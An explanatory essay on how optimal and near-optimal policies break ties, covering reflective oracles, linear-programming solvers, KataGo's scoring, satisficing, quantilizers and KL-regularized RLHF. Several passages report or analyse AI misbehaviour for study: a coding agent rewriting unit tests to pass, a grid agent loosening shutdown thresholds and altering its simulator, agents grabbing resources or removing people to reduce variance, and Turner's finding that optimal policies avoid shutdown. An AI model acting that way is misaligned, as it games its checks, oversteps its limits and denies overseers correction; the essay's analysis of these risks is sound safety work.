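A search algorithm produces the limit-computable oracle. It lists all questions and builds tables of approximate answers, first for one question, then for two, and so on. At each stage it runs the programs in those questions for a limited number of steps and checks whether the table contradicts their output. If it does, the algorithm tries another table, and if none works, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each table has only finitely many possible extensions, so every entry eventually stops changing except for ever finer adjustments, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

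More than one oracle may be consistent, and then the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the tables. Suppose two players both win if their pennies match and both lose if they differ. This game has three equilibria: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both toss a fair coin. Some reflective oracle leads to each. The players always win in the first two, but only half the time in the third. The order of the tables, like the list of actions in a selection theorem, serves only to complete the construction, yet it can determine what the agents do and, in this game, how often they win.

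## How differently can equally good policies behave?

Policies that tie on the stated objective can differ in everything it leaves out. Leike and Hutter's remark that it is "irrelevant" how AIXI breaks a tie is therefore true only for that objective.

Leike and Hutter's prior, which makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime, is an extreme case. It works by scrambling the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for m steps. Every program in the prior begins with a string of m bits and flips the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. All such strings have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, it expects the rest of the program to receive a series of fair coin tosses. It therefore expects the same rewards from every policy. But the agent's actual environment may not scramble its actions, and then they can have large effects.

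### Ten vases

A robot has to cross a building and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. At ten places it can pass a table on the left or on the right. Both routes are equally long, but one knocks over a vase. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the ten routes all earn the same total reward, so all 1,024 policies are optimal. Only one of them breaks no vases, 252 break exactly five, and one breaks all ten.

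If the robot tosses a fair coin at each table, it breaks five of the ten vases on average and has less than a 0.1 percent chance of breaking none. If its program instead chooses whichever tied action comes first on a list, and "left" comes first, it breaks every vase on the left. If all ten are on the left, a programmer could save them by swapping "left" and "right" on the list, without changing the robot's reward.

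Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize it for that. Turner also quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", so an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. In the building, if the route that breaks the vase is one step shorter at every table, the only optimal policy breaks all ten vases, and if it is one step longer, the only optimal policy breaks none, although the vases don't affect the reward in either case.

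Correcting the objective afterward may not help. Turner points out that if a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified, fixing the reward immediately does not undo the damage.

Tied policies can also collect different rewards, because only their expected totals have to be equal. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. All 1,024 possible sequences of choices have an expected total of 10. An agent that always takes the sure reward gets exactly 10. If it always gambles and the gambles are independent, its total has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If a single event, such as a market crash, decides all ten gambles, its total is either 20 or 0.

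A policy that always yields 10 and one that yields 20 or nothing with equal probability have the same average, but someone who would be ruined by getting nothing would strongly prefer the first. An objective could reflect this preference and break the tie by giving 20 less than twice the utility of 10. But designers often use a reward that counts money, points or completed tasks, and in the expected total of such a reward, a gain and an equally likely loss of the same size cancel out.

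### A variable that the solver doesn't need

Ties are also common in linear programming, which maximizes a linear objective under linear constraints. Suppose x₁ is a factory's output, x₂ is how far a valve on an unrelated tank is open, and each can be anything from 0 to 1. If the objective is to maximize x₁, every point with x₁ = 1 is optimal, whatever x₂ is. The two standard kinds of algorithm leave the valve in different positions.

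*Primal Dual Affine Scaling on GPUs* (2015) describes how the simplex method moves along the boundary of the permitted region from corner to corner until no neighboring corner improves the objective. If the method starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, it increases x₁ to 1 and stops with the valve shut. If it starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, it stops with the valve fully open. It never returns a position in between because it visits only corners.

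An interior-point method starts inside the region. Many such methods use a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls to minus infinity at the boundary, and gradually reduce its weight μ. In the form that *Long and winding central paths* (2014) gives, the method would here maximize

x₁ + μ (log x₁ + log(1 − x₁) + log x₂ + log(1 − x₂)).

For every positive μ, this objective has exactly one maximizer. x₂ appears only in the last two terms, whose sum is largest at x₂ = 0.5. The best x₁ is 0.910 for μ = 0.1, 0.990 for μ = 0.01 and 0.999 for μ = 0.001. As μ shrinks, the solution approaches x₁ = 1 with the valve half open. The barrier breaks the tie toward the middle value, much as an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes a learning agent choose evenly among tied actions.

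The same thing happens in larger problems. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) calls it well known that the barrier solutions converge to the analytic center of the set of optimal solutions. This is the optimal solution that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the variables that aren't zero in every optimal solution. *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex* (2022) states this result with the distances to the constraints also counted as variables. Since 1 − x₂ is one of these distances, the limit keeps x₂ away from both 0 and 1.

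The analytic center depends on how someone writes the constraints. If an engineer enters x₂ ≤ 1 twice by mistake, the barrier contains log(1 − x₂) twice, and the valve ends up one third open. If the constraint appears nine times, the valve ends up one tenth open. The objective and the permitted region are the same in each case.

### Unconstrained variables and extreme values

Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can influence "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

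In the valve problem, the simplex method sets the remaining variable to an extreme value, but the interior-point method does not. So when there is an exact tie, the extreme value comes from the algorithm. Russell's warning applies more strongly when the variable left out of the objective helps a little. If opening the valve increases the factory's capacity, so that x₁ can be at most 0.9 + 0.1x₂, then the only best solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and both algorithms open the valve completely. Energy, money and computing time are often useful in this way, even for goals that don't mention them.

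The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious". In its example, an AI that has to build as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world's industry, but one that only has to build 15, which an efficient factory can do, seems to have no reason to change anything else.

The post then argues that uncertainty brings the problem back. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is

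−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average of v and var(v) is its variance. A policy that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the AI builds spare capacity and takes control of its suppliers, it might reduce the variance to 0.01 and score −0.01. It could reduce the variance further by removing anyone who might interfere. A score based on the average alone would have left the ordinary policy tied with the extreme one. A penalty for variance breaks the tie, but here it does so in favor of the extreme policy.

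### Winning by half a point

In the board game Go, the player with more points wins, and the second player usually receives 7.5 extra points. DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo to win games, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by fifty. With perfect play, any position is either won or lost, so all moves that preserve a win are equally good under this objective, as in chess tablebases that store only the result.

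Morandin, Amato and colleagues write in *SAI* (2019) that AlphaGo was widely known among Go players to play suboptimal moves and often win by a small margin. They compared Leela Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaGo's successors, with their own program SAI, which can aim for a high score. Two strong amateurs reviewed 40 games, 20 won by each program, and estimated that Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 wins and 11 of Leela Zero's.

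Leela Zero still won more games overall. A move that gives up points can be worse for the score but just as good for winning, or better if it removes a small risk of losing. The comparison therefore measures the effect of ignoring the margin, but it doesn't separate exact ties in the chance of winning from cases in which Leela Zero gave up points for safety.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a program called KataGo that does take the margin into account. Wu wanted it to be more useful for analyzing human games and for playing handicap games, in which one player starts with an advantage. KataGo's utility for a final margin of x points is

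sign(x) + c × (2/π) arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of each search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

Suppose KataGo is certain to win, with an expected margin of 10 points on a board of width 19. If only winning counted, a move that gives up 5 points for nothing would be as good as any other. With c = 0.4, such a move lowers the utility by 0.066. A win and a loss differ by 2 in the first term, so keeping those 5 points is worth a reduction of about 3 percentage points in the chance of winning. The score term can therefore override a small difference in the chance of winning as well as break ties. But it always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so a certain win is better than a certain loss whatever the margins.

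KataGo also has a rule that only breaks ties. Near the end of a game, further moves often don't affect the score. If passing and playing on would lead to identical scores, a "tiny bias" toward passing helps end the game sooner.

### A theorem that depends on the tie-breaking rule

In work on catastrophic risk, whether a theorem is true can depend on an assumption about ties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who can't fully describe what they want. The designer gives an agent a proxy reward, which approximates the true reward, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

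One example is a coding agent whose reward could be the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) that its code passes. If the agent can pass every test either by fixing the code or by rewriting the tests, both earn the same reward. In another example, an agent that manages a power grid tries to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which creates a serious risk of a blackout.

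Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much the designer has to communicate. If the expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V‖q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The number q is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated proxy, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. D(V‖q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and q, measured in bits.

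In a simplified version of the model, an outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, but 90 percent of policies lead to safe outcomes. The two figures differ because most policies are incompetent. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, while most outcomes a superintelligent robot could bring about would look nothing like the world we know. An unrelated proxy then leads to a safe outcome 1 percent of the time, which makes q about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.9, the divergence is 3.2 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 3.2 million bits of information.

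Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a best policy may not exist and assume that one does. They also assume that the proxy ranks the outcomes from a highest one downward, possibly with ties, but this ranking doesn't guarantee a best policy. If policy n reaches the highest-ranked outcome with probability 1 − 1/n and a worse one otherwise, no policy is best. The theorem is about the true reward of the policy the agent carries out, and the model doesn't specify that policy when there is no maximizer. The proof also uses the ranking, going through the outcomes in that order to put an upper bound on the agent's expected true reward.

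A rule called consequentialist tie-breaking selects one policy when several are equally good. It uses a fixed list of all possible probability distributions over outcomes. Among the tied policies, the agent chooses one whose distribution comes earliest on the list. If several policies lead to that distribution, the agent takes the one that comes first on a separate list of policies.

This rule is needed because the theorem requires the true reward to be independent of which distributions the agent can reach, but allows it to be related to which policy leads to which distribution. In the simplified model, a policy chosen without any knowledge is much more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen the same way. The consequentialist rule prevents the agent from benefiting from this, because the agent must choose among distributions without considering which policies produce them.

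Suppose the designer uses a proxy that gives every outcome the same reward, so that it contains no information about the true reward and every policy is optimal. An agent that broke the tie by taking the first policy on a list would reach a safe outcome 90 percent of the time. By the theorem, this requires at least 3.2 million bits, so the theorem would be false for such an agent. Under consequentialist tie-breaking, the agent takes the first attainable outcome on a list of outcomes, which is safe 1 percent of the time.

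Whether the theorem applies to a real system therefore depends partly on how that system breaks ties. A program may have a fixed rule for this, such as doing nothing when all its options are equally good. But an agent with a constant reward is useless to its designer, and a more informative proxy usually leaves fewer ties for such a rule to break. The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the true reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a reward, and obtain a bound of the same form.

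### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

One could object that exact ties are mathematical accidents. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains a short proof that they have probability zero if the rewards come from a continuous distribution.

The value of a policy in a finite MDP is a weighted sum of the rewards for the states, where the weights depend on how often and how early the policy visits each state. Let x and x′ be the lists of weights for two policies, and r the list of rewards. The policies tie only if

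(x − x′) · r = 0.

If the lists x and x′ differ, the solutions of this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume in the space of all possible rewards, just as a line has no area in a square. A continuous distribution therefore gives it probability zero. The 1,024 policies in the building form 523,776 pairs, and because that number is finite, the probability that any such pair satisfies its equation is also zero. So if someone drew a separate reward for every state at random, the robot would almost certainly have only one best way to cross the building.

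The proof doesn't apply to policies with the same weights, because they tie whatever the rewards are. If the robot's model of the building records its position but not the vases, no reward based on that model can distinguish knocking a vase over from standing in the same spot and leaving it intact.

Designers also rarely draw rewards from a continuous distribution. They use −1 for each step, 1 for a win, or the number of tests passed. Suppose each route around a table has a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two routes tie at any given table with probability one half, and the chance of at least one tie among the ten tables is 1,023 in 1,024. Wu notes that in the training of programs like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, the outcome of each game gives only one binary result. Two policies can easily get the same result in every game, however different their moves are.

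A tiny change in the rewards removes these ties but leaves the robot's behavior just as arbitrary. Suppose the designer adds a random number between −10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹ to the reward for each route. With probability 1, only one policy is then optimal, but each of the 1,024 policies is equally likely to be it. A robot that follows the optimal policy still breaks five vases on average and is more than 99.9 percent likely to break at least one, just as when it tossed coins. The best and worst policies differ by at most 0.00000002 in total reward.

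An agent's beliefs can also make an arbitrary policy uniquely optimal. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. They can set this weight so that an agent that has followed the policy so far considers this environment about 99 percent likely. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward from deviating is then less than 0.01. As long as following the policy has a higher expected reward than that, the agent has only one optimal action at each step. The same construction works equally well for a policy that breaks every vase.

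Even when only one solution is optimal, an algorithm may not return it. Suppose we add 0.000001 × x₂ to the objective in the valve problem, so that the only optimal solution has the valve fully open. The simplex method finds this solution if it can detect such a small difference. An interior-point method that stops at μ = 0.0001 returns a valve position of 0.501, almost the same as when there was a tie. Leaving the valve half closed lowers the objective by only 0.0000005, far less than the method's error in x₁.

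## What does "within epsilon of the best" leave open?

Like an optimal policy, a policy that only has to come within ε of the optimal value can choose among tied actions, but it can also take worse ones as long as its total loss is at most ε. One can calculate how much deviation a given ε allows.

### A budget of one percent

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and ε is 0.01. Suppose also that values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

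The policy can incur all of its allowed loss in the distant future. Less than 1 percent of the discount weight remains after 459 steps, so a policy that acts optimally for that long can do anything afterwards. If a step lasts one second, that is less than eight minutes of optimal behavior. Making ε ten thousand times smaller only extends this period to 1,375 steps.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom in a proof about AIXI. For any computable policy, there is a dogmatic prior under which AIXI's value differs from the policy's by less than ε in every environment. The prior has to make AIXI follow the policy only until the remaining discount weight is below ε.

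The allowed shortfall can also be concentrated on unlikely events. If values range from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 0.01, an otherwise optimal policy can do anything after an event of probability 0.01, because even a complete loss then lowers the expected value by at most 0.01. The agent can create such an event itself by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 at the start and doing the worst thing available if it draws a 1.

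Later deviations can be more probable, because an agent that follows an optimal policy for k steps and then deviates with probability p loses at most p × 0.99ᵏ.

| Optimal steps before deviating | Discount weight left | Probability of deviating that the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 56% |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 100% |

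The agent can also lose a little at every step. A computer that always spends 1 percent of its working time on something else, and so gets a reward of 0.99 per step instead of 1, is still within epsilon of the best.

The budget limits only losses that the objective counts. Suppose that in the building with ten vases, the route that breaks a vase is one step longer at every table. A robot allowed up to three extra steps can break any three vases and has 176 acceptable combinations of routes instead of one.

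### Near the best at the start and far from it later

A policy within ε of the optimum at the start can be far from it later. Suppose an agent could always earn 1 a step, but its policy earns 1 for 459 steps and nothing afterwards. On a scale where the best policy from any step onward is worth 1, this policy is worth 0.99 at the start and 0 at step 460. Similarly, the agent that draws a 1 has a nearly optimal policy before the draw and the worst possible policy after it.

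Exactly optimal policies don't have this problem. Any loss after a history that can occur, while rewards still count, would lower the policy's value at the start.

Leike and Hutter define an optimal policy as one that attains the optimal value after every history, including histories the policy would never produce. Turner similarly requires an ε-optimal policy in an MDP to come within ε of the optimal value from every state. An agent that meets this stricter standard can't stop working at step 460 or misbehave because it drew a 1.

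But the stricter standard still allows a disaster that is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the agent earns 1 a step until it takes an irreversible action, after which no policy can earn anything. If it takes that action with probability p at each step, its loss is

p / (0.01 + 0.99p),

which equals 0.01 when p is 1 in 9,901. Until the disaster, the agent faces the same situation at every step, so its loss is always within the budget. After the disaster it loses nothing further, because no policy could do better. It has a 64 percent chance of taking the action within 10,000 steps, and with probability 1 it takes it at some point.

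### Agents that settle for good enough

Satisficing, discussed earlier as a theory of rational choice, is also a proposal for building AI systems that don't go to extremes. The designer sets a threshold, and the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches it.

Stuart Armstrong criticized this proposal in two posts, dated October 2011 and March 2015 on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page. In the first, he argued that a satisficing agent might turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer is very likely to reach the threshold. In the second, he argued that the deeper problem is that the agent's behavior is undefined.

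His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of at least 0.5. One minute from now it can press a button that makes a paperclip, which is enough. Before then, it could rewrite itself as a simple button-pressing program. It could also become a full maximizer of its utility function, because a maximizer would press the button too. Or it could become a maximizer of some unrelated quantity, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these plans reach the threshold, and the threshold doesn't rank them.

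When pressing the button is sufficient, the agent has no reason either to go to such trouble or to avoid it, unless effort lowers its utility. A designer can tell the agent to reach the threshold with as little effort as possible, but the agent then maximizes a second objective. A definition of effort that left out something important would again reward extreme plans.

Raising the threshold doesn't exclude maximization, because a policy with the highest expected utility passes any threshold that some policy can pass. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that instead make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. This excludes policies that push the variable as high as possible, unless the target is itself the maximum, but it still leaves many policies open. An agent with a target of 15 widgets could always make 15, or toss a coin and make either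 none or 30.

### Sampling from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that specifies how the agent chooses, which "within epsilon of the best" leaves open. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. A "quantilizer" ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

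The rule limits how much harm can come from things that the utility function leaves out. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer gives probability D(a)/q to each action in the top fraction and zero to those below it. An action on the borderline gets whatever probability remains. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If every action has some hidden cost c(a) that is zero or positive, then

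Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are costly. For q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as high.

Suppose a person would choose at random among 1,000 plans, two of which do 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.2. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the 100 highest-scoring plans. In the worst case, both harmful plans are among them, and the expected damage is 2. A maximizer takes the highest-scoring plan, and if that plan is harmful, the damage is 100.

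The post *When to use quantilization* explains why no other rule gives a better guarantee for the same gain. If a rule makes some action t times as likely as before, the expected cost can rise by a factor of t, because all the hidden cost may come from that action. Among rules that keep t at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

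A KL penalty offers no such protection against rare events. In the earlier example with x = e^100, a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to raise an event's probability from about 10^(−87) to 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make that event at most ten times as likely, even though its divergence from the base distribution is as large as 2.3 nats.

The limit also applies to Armstrong's first worry. If a person given a task would build a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000.

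### What the guarantee assumes

Ten times the baseline expected harm is acceptable only if the baseline is small. If people doing a job have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might have a 1-in-100 chance.

The hidden effects must also not be much better than the score suggests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true reward as the sum of a known score and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never above c and averages at least −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected score minus

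k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with hidden rewards of 100 and −100. The average is 0, so k is 0 and the person seems harmless. If the second action has a slightly higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 100, which is exactly the loss the formula allows.

The guarantee disappears if hidden rewards have no upper limit. Carey shows that when hidden losses are bounded but hidden gains are not, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the score has the best guarantee. If neither is bounded, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks fall into this last case, because even ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects.

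According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice, and over several choices the factors multiply. Suppose a trader makes a particular aggressive trade on one day in ten, and making it ten days in a row would crash a market. The trader would crash the market in one of every ten billion ten-day periods. If the aggressive trade has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it every day and is certain to crash the market.

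Taking the top tenth of whole ten-day plans restores the limit, so the crash is at most ten times as likely as before. But the agent gives up most of the benefit. If the score is the number of aggressive trades and the trader chooses independently each day, plans in the top tenth average 2.8 such trades, compared with 1 for the trader and 10 for the daily quantilizer.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In the first, the designer wanted a car to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded the car for being further to the right, and the agent that maximized it parked the car on the right-hand hill. In the second, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizing agent made the robot lean over and fall. In the third, the designer wanted a pinball player to score points without trapping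 the ball between two bumpers, but the score rewarded the points in the game, and the maximizing agent trapped the ball.

Carey approximated each quantilizer by training a network to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the hopping robot and 380 for pinball. On all three tasks, quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximizer. Compared with a network that copied all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball, and pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from staying close to human behavior, which plain copying also does.

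### Power-seeking by nearly optimal agents

Turner's main theorems concern exactly optimal policies. Turner measures power as roughly the optimal value an agent could expect from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions, and proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown.

An appendix extends this to ε-optimal policies. If one action leads to more power than another and is also more likely to be optimal for a randomly drawn reward function, then for some positive ε, both comparisons still hold for ε-optimal policies. An ε-optimal agent's power is at most ε below that of an optimal agent, so a difference in power remains if ε is smaller than the difference. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability that an action is part of some ε-optimal policy approaches the probability that it is part of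 an optimal one.

The theorem doesn't specify how large ε can be. Turner writes that it "may be extremely small" and that the results therefore "do not seem very practically interesting". Turner refers readers to a different extension that drops optimality altogether.

A small example shows how the result weakens as ε grows. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

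| ε | Shutdown is within ε of the best | Staying on is within ε of the best | Both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 76% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 84% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 98% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Staying on is acceptable for more reward functions at every ε below 1. At ε = 1, every policy is ε-optimal. Turner proves this for any ε at least as large as the range of possible rewards.

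The last column matters for what the agent does. Turner notes that the theorems concern only whether some ε-optimal policy seeks power, and that a tie-breaking rule could make an agent seek power less often. At ε = 0.1, an agent stays on for 65 percent of reward functions if it accepts shutdown whenever the standard allows that, and for 84 percent if it refuses shutdown whenever the standard allows that.

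### Training policies to differ

Some researchers use the freedom in near-optimality to find several different solutions to one task, so that a robot, for example, can switch if one stops working. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) trains a set of policies together to be as different as possible while each earns at least a fraction α of the best value. The measure of difference is the squared distance between each policy's features, such as the average position of an object, and those of its nearest neighbor in the set.

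They tested this on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each.

| Task | Policies per run | Required share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a rod through a maze | 10 | 80% |
| Push a cube | 5 | 80% |
| Press a button | 5 | 50% |
| Flip a cube | 5 | 50% |

Domino, an earlier method for the same constrained problem, found little variety. In the maze, most of its policies took the safe routes around the obstacles. In the button task, all five policies in a run often pressed with the same part of the robot, although that part varied between random seeds. Braun and colleagues attribute this to exploration. To switch from one way of pressing to another, a policy has to pass through behavior that gets much less reward, so small changes to the policy rarely lead to a new way of pressing.

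Braun and colleagues' method first searches over whole movement paths. It then starts from the best and most varied of these to train policies that can react to what happens. It produced 1.5 times as much diversity as the strongest alternative, at similar task performance. The policies pushed the cube in different directions and pressed the button with different parts of the robot. But when Braun and colleagues trained on varied examples without continuing to reward diversity, the policies became alike again.

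*Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) requires each policy to visit roughly the same states as an expert, as measured by KL divergence, instead of earning a set share of the best value. To control variety, it pushes policies apart when they are closer than a chosen distance and pulls them together when they are farther apart. In simulations of a walking robot, the method found varied behaviors that performed well and coped better with changed obstacles.

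*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the designer's uncertainty into the objective for language models. Suppose one of two answers is right, and the first is right with probability 0.9. A model that gives a single answer should always give the first. If the model samples several answers independently and succeeds when any of them is right, each sample should be the first answer with probability 0.9 when it samples two, and 0.63 when it samples five. The paper proves that an optimal policy of this kind spreads its answers over the more probable candidates in proportions calculable in advance.

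The usual RLHF objective contains no incentive to cover all the acceptable answers. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy the objective by concentrating on a few high-reward answers close to the reference policy, and that RLHF often produces a model with low diversity.

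## Which policy does training select?

When many policies are optimal or nearly optimal, a learning algorithm still ends up with only one, and the standard theorems about such algorithms don't identify which. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), for example, defines the goal of learning as finding any policy that is ε-optimal from every state. To predict which policy the algorithm will find, one has to look at how it works and at any penalty it adds to the objective.

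### A penalty that leaves one best policy

The KL penalty in RLHF also breaks ties. Suppose an agent chooses once among finitely many actions, and action a earns r(a). Let π_ref(a) be the probability of a under the reference policy, and let τ, the temperature, be the weight of the penalty. The agent maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ D(π‖π_ref).

Exactly one policy does this:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z,

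where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

τ log Z − τ D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only if π equals π*.

Suppose three actions earn 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Without the penalty, every mixture of the first two actions is optimal. With τ = 1, the only optimal policy takes the three actions 16, 48 and 36 percent of the time. With τ = 0.1, it takes the first two 25 and 75 percent of the time and the third less than 0.01 percent. The tied actions keep their 1 to 3 odds from the reference policy because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. As τ falls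 to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the best actions.

An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, since the divergence from a uniform distribution over n actions is log n minus the entropy. In a one-step problem, it therefore gives tied actions equal probability.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that, without the penalty, a language model's optimal policy always gives the response with the highest reward. This assumes that only one response has the highest reward. If several do, the unpenalized objective doesn't determine how the policy chooses among them. The penalty makes the optimal policy unique as long as Z is finite, but Z can be infinite when rewards are heavy-tailed.

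### Ties that depend on later steps

In a problem with several steps, a penalty at every step can favor one of two tied first actions because of what happens afterwards. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. With the penalty included, the value of a state s is

V(s) = τ log Σ π_ref(a) exp(q(s, a)/τ),

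where q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state. The best policy takes action a with a probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(q(s, a)/τ).

Suppose an agent first goes left or right and then chooses between two actions. On the left, both actions earn 1. On the right, one earns 1 and the other earns 0. The agent can get 1 either way, so both first moves are optimal. Assume there is no discounting and that the reference policy picks each option with probability 1/2 at every choice.

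The left state has value 1 at every temperature. The right state has value τ log((exp(1/τ) + 1)/2), which is about 1 − 0.69τ at low temperatures. This is 0.931 at τ = 0.1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.01, so the gap between the two states shrinks to zero as τ does. But the policy divides the gap by τ before exponentiating it, which gives exp(0.69), or about 2. The agent therefore remains about twice as likely to go left as right as the temperature falls, and its probability of going left approaches 2/3.

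Counting plans gives the same answer. The reference policy gives each of the four possible plans a probability of 1/4. Three of them earn 1, and at a low temperature the agent follows each of those about a third of the time. Two of the three start by going left, so the agent goes left first about two thirds of the time.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest expected penalty, provided that penalty is finite for at least one optimal policy. An agent that goes right has to take the same second action every time, which adds a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while an agent that goes left can keep choosing by coin toss without penalty. Going left two thirds of the time has an expected penalty of 0.288 nats, compared with 0.347 for going left half the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later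 penalty counts for less, and the agent goes left 65 percent of the time.

### Temperature decoupling

Jhaveri and colleagues propose a method, the "temperature decoupling gambit", that removes this effect of later steps. It calculates the values at one temperature, σ, and then chooses actions at a higher temperature, τ. Both temperatures fall to zero, but σ falls faster, for example as τ².

In the two-step problem, the gap between the states is then about 0.69σ, so the odds of going left are about 2 to the power σ/τ. With σ = τ², the agent goes left 51.7 percent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.2 percent at τ = 0.01, approaching an even split as τ goes to 0. In general, the limiting policy in every state is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions, with probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The drawback is that at any positive temperature, the agent's policy is not optimal for the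 penalized objective.

The difference matters to a designer who wants to discourage an action without forbidding it, such as using controversial phrases in generated text, an example Jhaveri and colleagues mention. The designer could give the action a low probability in the reference policy, so that the agent would still take it when nothing else is as good. But with a single temperature, the agent may take it very often even when equally good alternatives exist.

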